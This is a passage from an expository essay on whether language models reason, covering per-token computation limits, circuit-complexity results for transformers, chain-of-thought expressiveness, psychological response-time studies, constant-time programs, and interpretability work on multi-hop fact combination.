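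Du and colleagues' 2026 system also varies the number of loops. It can use fewer loops for the prompt than for the answer, and it cuts the number for the prompt further when requests have been waiting too long, so a question may get less computation because the server is busy. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different passages, using fewer loops often lowered accuracy only slightly. A looped version of the OLMo model answered 38.5% of the questions correctly with 32 loops and 38.0% with four. Huginn's accuracy fell more, from 33.8% with 32 loops to 24.3% with eight.

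The clearest case of a deployed model with variable computation is LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Meituan. Some of its experts return their input unchanged, and the more of these the router picks, the less computation the token gets. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the model uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, or about 37 to 63 billion operations, not counting attention. A controller keeps the average near 27 billion parameters, because the model would otherwise use the experts that do nothing too little. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes a smaller successor that works the same way and uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion parameters per token.

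Meituan says it chose this design because difficult tokens may need more computation than easy ones. In a test on smaller models, the version with variable computation predicted text better than one that used the same average amount but spread it evenly across tokens. This is good evidence that the router puts the extra computation where it helps. As with Graves's network, though, it helps with predicting the next token, which isn't the same as solving a problem that people find hard.

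LongCat-Flash's computation per token varies, but it has a maximum. The footnote's example still applies, because it works for any fixed maximum. A recurrent-depth model has no built-in maximum, since it could in principle keep looping, but whoever runs it has to stop it at some point. Du and colleagues never used more than 32 loops.

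## What can be computed in one pass, and what do written steps add?

Any fixed limit on computation puts some problems out of reach of a single pass. To find out which ones, theorists have concentrated on how many steps a pass can do one after another, which is a better guide than the total number of operations. A pass through a large model takes billions of operations, but the chips do most of them in parallel, and only the layers have to run in order.

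### A single pass as a shallow circuit

They study this with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn several 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and outputs 1 if there are enough of them, as in a majority vote. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Multiplying two whole numbers is in TC0, so the results below don't rule out a model computing 17 × 24 in one pass.

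Nearly all language models are transformers, the layered design described earlier. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such results, explains the basic idea of these proofs. Each part of a layer does arithmetic that a small circuit of fixed depth can reproduce. The hardest part to reproduce is averaging information over many tokens, which needs threshold gates. Joining the small circuits for all the layers gives a deeper circuit, but its depth depends only on the number of layers, not on the length of the text.

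The theorem assumes that the model's precision, the number of bits it uses for each value, grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, which is about 10 for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million. That is enough to record a position in the text. Real models use a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a model with fixed precision can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits can't determine whether most of their inputs are 1.

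*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the input's length. Making the model slightly deeper as the input gets longer, for instance by looping its layers, probably takes it beyond TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal connect the limit to the parallelism that made transformers successful. Developers can train transformers at enormous scale because chips process all the tokens of a text in parallel. The two researchers suspect that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

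### Problems outside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that a single pass can't solve correctly for inputs of every length. One is working out what follows from rules like "if A and B, then C". Another is satisfiability, which means checking whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

Both of these depend on unproved assumptions. The rules problem is among the hardest in P, the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Satisfiability is among the hardest in NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. TC0 lies inside P, and P lies inside NP, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved that TC0 and P are different. Almost no expert expects them to be the same, but if they were, a single pass could in principle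 handle the rules problem.

The AI-generated proofs of late 2026 haven't settled the matter. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. On December 3, in the same blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he still didn't expect to live to see a proof of P ≠ NP "by man or machine". Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), thinks one is not far off. Such a proof would confirm that satisfiability is outside TC0, but it would leave the rules problem open.

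Merrill and Sabharwal also list planning, and the result for planning needs no unproved assumption. General planning, which allows any set of actions, is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Problems in TC0 need only a logarithmic amount, and theorists proved in the 1960s that programs with polynomial memory can solve more problems than programs with logarithmic memory. Therefore, no model can tell in one pass, for every planning problem, whether a plan exists.

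This result is firmer than the footnote's example and concerns the task that Kambhampati's group tests, but it doesn't carry over to those tests. Blocksworld is much easier than planning in general, because you can always solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the goal's towers from the bottom up. Also, all the results on the list apply only to inputs that are "large enough". Merrill and Sabharwal say that a model may easily solve the same problems when the input is short.

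Church and Turing proved that the footnote's question about first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program answers every case correctly. The best-known undecidable problem is whether a given program will ever stop. Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that no general method can settle this, even for programs that start with no input.

A short argument shows why, for programs that do take an input. Suppose a program H could always tell correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the program would stop, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. When D is given its own text, it stops exactly if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

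The argument applies equally to a person who follows any fixed method, because a program could follow the same method. (The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human insight goes beyond all such methods, but most logicians disagree.) Failing to answer every question about first-order logic therefore doesn't distinguish language models from people. The relevant difference is that a model that has to answer in one token can't keep looking for a proof, as a logician or a search program can.

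### Following a chain of pointers

A small puzzle makes the difference between one pass and many easier to see. Each of these eight cells contains the number of another cell:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The task is to start at cell 1 and follow *k* pointers. If *k* is 4, the path is 4, 6, 2, 7, and the answer is 7.

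A model allowed to write out the path needs one token per pointer. In each pass, it only has to find the cell whose number it has just written and copy the contents. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of a transformer, that *k* written tokens are enough to follow *k* pointers, for any *k*.

A model that has to answer immediately must do all the lookups within its layers. The obvious way is to do one per layer, finding 4 in the first, 6 in the second and so on, so a 36-layer model can follow about 36 pointers. Models can learn this method. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes models trained to chain several facts in one pass. Changing the first intermediate result had the most effect in the first layer, and changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third.

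A much faster method is to replace every pointer, in each round, with the pointer of the cell it leads to. After one round, each cell points two steps ahead, and the row becomes 6, 3, 5, 2, 4, 7, 8, 1. After two rounds, each cell points four steps ahead, and cell 1 contains 7, the answer. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 pointers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses this kind of doubling for a related task, in which the chain runs backward through a text. Doubling doesn't work directly for the row above, where cell 1 points forward to cell 4, because a language model computes each token's list of numbers only from that token and the ones before it.

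Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, used this restriction to prove the first limit on multi-layer language models that needs no unproved assumption. In their version of the task, the model has to apply a series of functions, each to the result of the one before. A model with *L* layers can't do this for *L* functions if:

number of heads × head dimension × precision ≤ n^(1/16^L)

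Heads are the parallel parts of the attention step, n is the length of the prompt, and the number of heads times the head dimension usually equals the model's width. For a width of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 4,096 × 16 = 65,536. With a single layer, the condition holds only for prompts of at least 65,536^16 tokens, or about 10^77, and each additional layer makes the required prompt vastly longer. Every model of fixed size fails at some length, but this theorem gives no reason to expect failure at lengths that occur in practice.

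### How much each written token adds

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a model can solve grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. They compared the model with a Turing machine, a simple computer whose control unit moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A Turing machine is slow, but it can carry out any procedure an ordinary computer can.

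A transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the control unit's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To produce the next token, the model needs to know which symbol is now under the control unit, although the text never contains the whole tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how the model can reconstruct it:

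1. Add up all the earlier moves to get the current position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the control unit was in that position.
3. Read off the symbol it wrote there.

This takes a fixed number of layers, so t steps of the machine cost t tokens. The results for an input of length n are:

| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Multiplying two numbers |
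| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | No known problem where the steps help |
| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of memory states | Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps |
| About n² | Some problems believed to be well outside TC0 | Finding out whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Working out what follows from a set of if-then rules |

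The cups are a version of an example in Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A circuit of fixed depth can work out the final order of four cups. Most theorists believe that it can't do this for five, but a model that writes down the order after each swap can.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a Turing machine can do everything a transformer does with t written tokens in roughly n² + t² steps, so a polynomial number of tokens never takes the model beyond P. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that even a small increase in the number of written steps lets transformers solve problems they couldn't solve before.

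The positive results assume a slightly idealized transformer. Its attention step gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest, and it can apply normalization, which rescales values, to selected parts of its internal lists. Its numerical precision may grow with the logarithm of the total length of the text. The upper limits hold with or without the changes to attention and normalization. Later work has removed some of the idealization. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer with fixed precision can compute anything a circuit with T gates can by writing T tokens, provided its width grows slightly with the length of the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can imitate any Turing machine if they can write without limit.

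Actual models can write only a limited amount. For a question of n = 1,000 tokens, n² is a million tokens and n³ is a billion. Both exceed the 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example of a real context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that running a polynomial number of passes with a large model is probably impractical.

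### What training finds

The positive theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but researchers construct these parameters by hand, and training may never find them. In the experiments on chaining facts within one pass, models needed a great deal of training data to learn to do it. A model with enough layers for a calculation may also rely on a shortcut that happens to work on its training examples.

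*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) looks for the effect of limited depth in ordinary tests, with prompts of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. It compares immediate answers with written steps on benchmarks sorted by the depth they seem to require. Once the answers were extracted correctly, writing steps lowered accuracy in only one combination of model and test. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters lost 28.7 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The paper puts HumanEval in a class above TC0, where written steps should help most, so depth alone evidently doesn't explain how much they help.

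Written steps can also help by making each choice easier to learn. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat an answer as a choice among N possibilities. They derive approximate upper limits on the error, which grow as follows:

direct answer: N^(2/d)

answer in steps: m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d)

Here each m is the number of options at one step, N is the product of all the m's, and d measures how many independent ways the inputs vary. If N is 10,000 and d is 4, the direct answer gives 100, while four steps with ten options each give about 12.6. Using thirteen or so yes/no steps instead gives about 19, because each extra step adds another chance of error. In this theory, more steps reduce the error only up to a point.

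The researchers found some support for this in Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its uncertainty about the next token was about ten times lower in written solutions to school math problems than in Wikipedia text. When the model had to give the answer immediately, its uncertainty was about the same as in Wikipedia text.

### Do the limits apply to whole answers and agents?

Sikka and Sikka, whose operation counts for a small Llama model came up earlier, draw a far broader conclusion from the cost of a token. They put this cost at about N² × d operations, where N is the length of the prompt and d is the model's width. According to their theorem, a language model "or an LLM-based agent" will unavoidably hallucinate if the prompt contains a task that requires n³ operations or more, with n smaller than N. (An agent is a model that software allows to carry out tasks over many steps. By hallucinating, they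 mean doing the task incorrectly, even if the answer happens to be right.)

This is partly true for a single pass. The proof relies on the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that for any given time limit, some problems take longer to solve. But the theorem doesn't show that the paper's examples are among those problems, and several of the examples don't work.

One example is multiplying two n × n matrices, or square tables of numbers. The textbook method takes n³ multiplications, but Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exact exponent is 9/4, so the best methods need about n^2.25 operations. Even the textbook method fits the budget. Two 100 × 100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so N² is at least 400 million, while the method takes one million multiplications. Sikka and Sikka limit this example to matrices where n is larger than the number of tokens in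 the model's vocabulary. With gpt-oss's vocabulary, such a matrix would have more than 40 billion entries, too many for any model to take as input.

Another task is to list every string of k tokens that can be made from n given tokens. There are n^k of them, so the list grows exponentially with k. Sikka and Sikka add that a model couldn't give the correct number of strings either, but that only requires calculating n^k, which takes a few multiplications.

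They also argue that agents can't check each other's work, because checking is often harder than doing the task. Their example is verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. Brute force would require comparing about 60 quadrillion routes, but a method published in 1962 needs only about 400 million steps. With many more cities, the problem becomes extremely hard in the worst case for every known method, whoever carries it out. Many other tasks, such as Blocksworld planning, have solutions that are easy to check.

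The most serious problem is that the proof limits the computation for one token, but the conclusion is about an entire answer. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve any problem in P if it can write enough tokens, and P includes every task that takes n³ steps.

Sikka and Sikka don't believe that reasoning models overcome the limit, though they call this an intuition that they plan to analyze further. Their first reason is that each token of the trace still gets the same amount of computation, and a single step could need more. This isn't a general obstacle, because imitating a Turing machine breaks any computation into steps small enough for one pass. Their second reason is that models are allowed too few tokens for many tasks, which is a real limit. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time, takes at least 1,048,575 moves with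 20 disks, more than most models can write out in one go. But this limit comes from the length of the answer, and a person with too little paper would face it too.

### One pass, the loop, or the model with tools?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue in a footnote that chain of thought changes the original prompt or training. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 paper partly supports them. They write that the theorem does not cover a model that takes its own earlier output into account, so the limit on one pass and the power of written steps apply to different systems.

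The reply is weaker as an objection to counting those steps as reasoning. "Let's think step by step" is the same sentence for every problem and contains nothing about the answer, so any work specific to the problem has to come from the model's extra passes. Many current models write steps without being asked, with no change to the prompt. Their training has changed, but that explains where a procedure came from, not whether the model is carrying it out, and children also learn long division from worked examples. A model may have learned only what the steps look like, but researchers can find that out only by testing it.

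The dispute is partly about which system is supposed to be reasoning. One candidate is the single pass, because everything the model has learned is in its parameters, and the surrounding software only picks tokens and adds them to the text. If a pass only matches patterns, it may seem odd that repeating it should produce anything else. Riedmiller (2025) takes a related view in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, a master's thesis that builds on Kambhampati's comparison. Riedmiller classes neural networks as System 1 and symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules, as System 2, and argues that intelligent behavior requires both.

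A sequence of steps can have properties that no single step has. At each step, a Turing machine's control unit does the same amount of work, looking up what to do for one state and one symbol, yet the machine can search for proofs. If constant work per step ruled out reasoning, no program running on such a machine could reason.

This is also the best argument for treating the model and its growing text as the unit. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the pass acts as the control unit and the text as the tape, and neither can do much without the other. The loop they form still counts as the model "on its own" because no outside program checks its work. Its total computation can grow with the difficulty of the problem, so Kambhampati and colleagues' premise about constant time doesn't apply to it. This makes reasoning possible but doesn't show that it happens. A trained model may write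 far more than a problem needs, or make an early mistake and build on it.

The third candidate is the model together with tools such as calculators, search programs and proof checkers. People reason with paper and software too, and mathematicians get credit for proofs they couldn't have held in their heads. A model with a proof checker can satisfy Kambhampati's own definition of principled reasoning, which includes a guess followed by a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He considers this a higher standard than journals normally require.

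Kambhampati could answer that the model still only guesses and that the guarantee comes from the checker, as it does in his LLM-Modulo proposal. He would be right about the guarantee, but "only guesses" gives the model little credit for finding the proof. A checker can test a proposed proof of VP ≠ VNP, but it cannot find one.

Sometimes people do the checking. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm, published the same week, for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The three people who published it wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had then verified and simplified the work.

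## Can response time show whether a system is deliberating?

Kambhampati and colleagues infer how a model arrives at its answers from how long it takes to respond. Psychologists have made similar inferences since the nineteenth century, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people on a task with and without a mental step and took the difference as the duration of that step. Some of these inferences have held up well, but others have been wrong for a reason that also applies to machines.

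### Memory scanning and mental rotation

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, timed how long people take to check whether a digit is on a short list they have just memorized. Eight students saw between one and six digits, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it hadn't. They pulled the wrong lever only 1.3% of the time, and their average times fitted a straight line:

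response time in milliseconds ≈ 397 + 38 × number of digits on the list

A list of one digit therefore took about 435 milliseconds and a list of six about 625. In a second experiment, students kept the same list for 180 trials in a row, and each digit again added 38 milliseconds. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorized ones in turn, at 25 to 30 per second, about four times as fast as anyone can say digits silently.

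Each extra digit added about as much time to a "yes" as to a "no", which also suggested that people don't stop when they find the digit. If they did, they would on average check only about half the list before answering "yes", so each extra digit would add half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no".

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, found a similar straight line with pictures. Eight participants each saw 1,600 pairs of drawings of objects made of ten cubes, joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, rotated by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so participants couldn't answer by spotting a distinctive feature.

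When the two drawings of an object had the same orientation, participants took about one second to respond. At 180 degrees apart, they took four to six seconds, depending on the person. The average rate was about 60 degrees per second. The rate was similar whether the object turned in depth or the drawing turned flat on the page, although turning in depth changes the drawing far more. Participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

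Both experiments changed the workload by known amounts and kept the rest of the task the same. The evidence is the time that each extra digit or degree adds, regardless of how fast the responses are overall. Sternberg's students, for example, needed only about half a second, far less than people take to work out 17 × 24.

Townsend (1990) points out in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that even a straight line has more than one possible explanation. Suppose people compare all the digits at once but have a fixed capacity to share among them. With six digits, each comparison gets a sixth of the capacity and takes six times as long, so all six finish after 6 × 38 = 228 milliseconds, the same time they would take one after another. Sternberg had ruled out independent parallel comparisons, but not ones that share a limited capacity.

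Townsend treats response time that rises with load mainly as evidence of limited capacity, but says that constant response time can, under certain conditions, be strong evidence of parallel processing. A psychologist who found that a system took the same time for every load would therefore suspect parallel processing first. That would be fairly accurate for a forward pass, which does most of its work in parallel.

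### Fast choices and slow choices

Researchers have also used response times to classify people's choices as intuitive or deliberate, taking fast choices to be intuitive because intuition is fast. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) object to this reverse inference because a choice can be fast without being intuitive, even if intuitive choices are fast.

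The term "reverse inference" comes from brain imaging, where the same mistake was common. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes how researchers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region, as a sign of mental conflict. Later work found that effort without conflict also activates the region.

A choice can also be slow because the person likes both options about equally. People choose quickly when they much prefer one. If an experimenter offers excellent ales and poor bourbons, people will choose ale quickly, and if the ales are poor and the bourbons excellent, they will choose bourbon quickly. Neither result would show that people intuitively prefer one drink to the other.

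Krajbich and colleagues first tested this on generosity. Twenty-five people each made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money between themselves and a stranger. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1 seconds, because more of the questions made selfishness an easy choice. The difference therefore did not show that selfishness is intuitive. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued money for the stranger, and then calculated how much more the person valued one option than the other. When this gap was equally large, selfish and generous choices took the same time.

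In a second data set, 41 people made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. They chose the immediate money about half the time, and the two kinds of choice took about equally long. Krajbich and colleagues then dropped 76 of the questions so that taking the money now was usually the more attractive option. In the remaining data, choosing the immediate money took 1.15 seconds and choosing to wait took 1.26, a statistically significant difference that seemed to show that impatience is intuitive.

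The third test repeated an influential 2012 experiment by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who had found that faster decisions were more cooperative. Players in groups of four each decided how much of 40 units of money to put into a common pot. In the original, each unit contributed paid 0.5 units to every member of the group. Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play that version and two others, with payments of 0.3 and 0.9:

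| Payment to each member per unit | Average contribution | Contribution of the faster half | Contribution of the slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster players were more selfish when cooperation was expensive and more generous when it was cheap. The difference at 0.5 was too small to be statistically reliable. If cooperation were the fast, intuitive response, the faster half should have given more in all three versions. Evans, Dillon and Rand came to a similar view of response times the same year in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (2015). They argue that conflict between the options drives response times, so the most selfish and the most generous decisions are both quick.

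Comparing the speed of two choices is also a poor way to tell whether either was deliberate. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, notes that the faster choice may still be slow enough to be deliberate. For example, a person can do a fair amount of thinking in 2.8 seconds.

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique*, agree that nobody should label a choice intuitive because it was fast, and note that Evans and Stanovich had already warned against this. But they defend using response times in experiments that create a conflict on purpose. In one, participants might read that there is a 99.5% chance that Paul is a nurse, followed by a description that makes Paul seem more like a doctor. Most people go by the description, but they take about five seconds longer than when the description and the percentage agree,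 which suggests that many of them notice the conflict.

This slowdown shrinks when the percentage is less extreme, such as 70%, but people who go by the percentage take the same time in both cases. Pennycook and colleagues think a theory with two types of thinking explains this pattern more easily than closeness between the options does. Like Sternberg, they compare conditions that differ in one known respect.

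LeCun's observation that people spend longer on harder problems also has some support. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* reports that people with higher intelligence scores were faster than others on simple tests but took longer to reach correct solutions on hard ones. But taking longer doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) gave 391 people a well-known three-question test with tempting wrong answers and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy.

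People readily take a machine's delay as a sign of deliberation. The blog post *The Edge of a Second* describes a 2026 experiment in which 240 people used OpenAI's GPT-4o through an interface that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing the first token. After the wait, the text appeared at the same speed for everyone. On a seven-point scale of thoughtfulness, answers scored 5.76 after the shortest wait and about 6.1 after the two longer ones, a small difference that came entirely from the wait.

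### Programs that compute in constant time

With a simple program, anyone can read the code and see whether it works out its answers or looks them up. Some programs of each kind take the same time for every input.

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each comparison takes the numbers in two positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. Comparisons in the same layer involve different positions, so a chip can do them simultaneously. Fonollosa (2018), in *Joint Size and Depth Optimization of Sorting Networks*, gives a network that sorts any eight numbers with 19 comparisons in six layers, and no network can do it with fewer of either. A network of this size sorts the list 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6, 4 as follows:

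| Layer | Positions compared | List afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3, 2–4, 5–7, 6–8 | 5 1 8 2 6 3 7 4 |
| 2 | 1–5, 2–6, 3–7, 4–8 | 5 1 7 2 6 3 8 4 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 1 5 2 7 3 6 4 8 |
| 4 | 3–5, 4–6 | 1 5 2 6 3 7 4 8 |
| 5 | 2–5, 4–7 | 1 3 2 4 5 7 6 8 |
| 6 | 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |

If the list is already in order, the network still makes all 19 comparisons but swaps nothing. According to a theorem that Fonollosa uses, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list of numbers, so checking the 256 possible lists of zeros and ones is enough to prove the network correct. This meets Kambhampati's requirement that it be possible to establish that the procedure is correct.

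A lookup table can do the same job for single digits. It has a row containing the sorted version of each of the 100 million possible lists of eight digits. To sort the list above, the program goes to row 52,817,364 and copies out 12345678. This also takes the same time for every list, but someone had to sort all the lists beforehand.

Timing the two programs would not show which one compares numbers and which one copies answers. Even if one were faster, it might only be running on a better chip. A better test is to enter eight twenty-digit numbers. The sorting network sorts them with the same 19 comparisons, while the lookup table has no row for them.

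A program that looks ahead in a game does something closer to deliberation than sorting, which may seem too mechanical to count as reasoning. If the game has exactly three possible moves at every turn and the program looks four moves ahead, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sequences of moves. The program scores the position at the end of each sequence and then works backward, choosing the move that is best for it on its own turns and worst for it on its opponent's turns. It always calculates 81 scores and makes 40 choices among three options, whether the best move is obvious or very hard to find.

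In chess, the number of possible moves varies, and programs usually save time by skipping sequences that can't affect the choice. But a user can set a chess program to take exactly ten seconds over every move. It then spends as long on an obvious recapture as on the hardest decision of the game, and it searches through possible continuations both times.

Cryptographers make programs run in constant time so that the timing doesn't reveal secrets. For example, a program might check a secret code of 16 characters, each with 16 possible values. If it stops at the first wrong character, an attacker can try all 16 values for the first character, see which one makes the program take slightly longer, and move on to the second. This takes at most 256 attempts, compared with up to 18 quintillion for blind guessing.

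A safe version compares all 16 characters before returning a result, even when an early comparison has already settled the answer, just as Sternberg's students went through the whole list. Encryption software takes the same precaution in calculations with secret keys, which can involve thousands of multiplications. This is meant to prevent anyone from learning from the timing what the program is computing. Fonollosa mentions secure computing as one of the uses of sorting networks.

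### Constant time as evidence

The amount by which an observation should change someone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation would be under each of two explanations:

odds afterward = odds before × (probability of the observation if the system reasons ÷ probability if it retrieves)

The same rule works for any pair of explanations. Suppose a psychologist, before Sternberg's experiment, thought it equally likely that people scan a memorized list digit by digit and that they have the whole list available at once. Suppose the psychologist also thought a rising line was 90% likely if people scan and 10% likely if they don't. A rising line would then multiply the odds of scanning by nine, making scanning 90% likely. The experiment was informative because a flat line was also possible and would reduce that probability to 10%.

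Response time can't show whether a standard language model is deliberating. Its designers fix the number of operations per token before training begins, so that number is constant whether the trained model reasons or retrieves. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the model reasons should still think so after learning that its computation per token is constant.

The number of operations a model performs per token can't show what it has learned to do, because the formula for that number contains the number of parameters but not their values. A model starts with random parameters and produces gibberish, and after training it produces fluent text with the same number of operations per token. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning made R1-Zero far better at mathematics without changing the number of operations per token at a given context length.

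If constant computation per token ruled out reasoning, it would do so for every setting of the parameters. That would include the settings Merrill and Sabharwal constructed by hand, which let a transformer carry out any procedure a computer can, one written step at a time.

Response time can still be informative where training affects it. In LongCat-Flash, the router learns which tokens get more computation. In any model, training influences how many tokens the model writes before it stops.

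Kambhampati could object that constant timing is evidence when we know nothing else about a system. If a sealed box answered every question equally quickly, it would be reasonable to suspect a lookup table, because tables usually behave this way and search programs usually don't. But engineers know how a transformer works, and its constant computation follows from the design, so the timing adds no evidence once the design has been taken into account. We still don't know how many models with this design learn to reason, and timing can't help settle that because it is the same for all of them.

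### What a fixed budget rules out

Kambhampati's best reply would be about how much computation a model does, rather than whether that amount is constant. A model limited to a fixed number of steps can't carry out a procedure that needs more, however well it is trained. Similarly, a game-playing program that looks four moves ahead will miss a win that takes five, unless its scoring happens to favor the right move.

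We can calculate the limit for sorting. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so 19 comparisons can distinguish at most 2¹⁹ = 524,288 cases. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so no method that relies on comparing two numbers at a time can always sort them with 19 comparisons, even if it chooses each comparison based on the results of earlier ones.

Beating this kind of limit can be strong evidence of retrieval. If a program sorted every list of ten numbers with only 19 comparisons, it would have to get information some other way, such as from a table. If a language model reliably answered the question about 500 applications of SHA-1 in a single token, it would almost certainly have seen the answers. A child who says "408" a quarter of a second after hearing "17 times 24" has probably memorized the answer.

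The evidence in these cases comes from comparing what the system achieved with what its fixed amount of computation allows. This comparison supports Kambhampati and colleagues' argument about the logic question in their footnote, since no fixed amount of computation is enough to find every proof. It doesn't support their argument about 17 × 24, because a single pass can be enough for multiplication.

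Constant response time also doesn't settle whether a model deliberates on planning tests. Five blocks can stand on a table in only 501 different arrangements, so a search program can examine all of them with a tiny fraction of the billions of operations a model performs in one pass. Some of that search has to happen in order, and the number of operations alone doesn't show whether a trained model does anything like it, but the number isn't obviously too small. The limit also applies to each token separately, so a model that writes out its steps can do more computation with every token.

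People often have to think within fixed limits too. A chess player who gets ten seconds for every move can still work through a short line, though not one that takes five minutes to calculate.

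## Do models look ahead or combine facts within a single pass?

Timing can't show what a model does during a forward pass, but researchers can examine the pass itself. They record the numbers that each layer sends to the next, work out what some of them represent, and change them to see whether the answer changes. They also give models questions that take several steps to answer, without letting them write the steps down.

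These studies look for three abilities. The first is combining facts, such as working out which state Dallas is in and then naming that state's capital. The second is choosing a word in advance, as a poet might choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. The third is searching, which means trying out sequences of actions and comparing where they lead, the usual way to solve a planning problem. There is good evidence that some language models combine facts and choose words in advance. A chess network also looks several moves ahead in a single pass, but the evidence that language models search over sequences of actions in a single pass is much weaker.

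### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might combine two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It might also have learned a direct association from texts that mention both cities. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Haiku's internal computations to find out.

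The researchers trained a replacement model that imitates much of the computation in Haiku's layers using 30 million "features". Many features respond to a recognizable idea, such as Texas or the need to name a capital. The researchers then traced which features raised the activity of which others and drew the main connections as a graph. Because the replacement model imitates Haiku imperfectly, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by turning groups of features up or down in Haiku itself.

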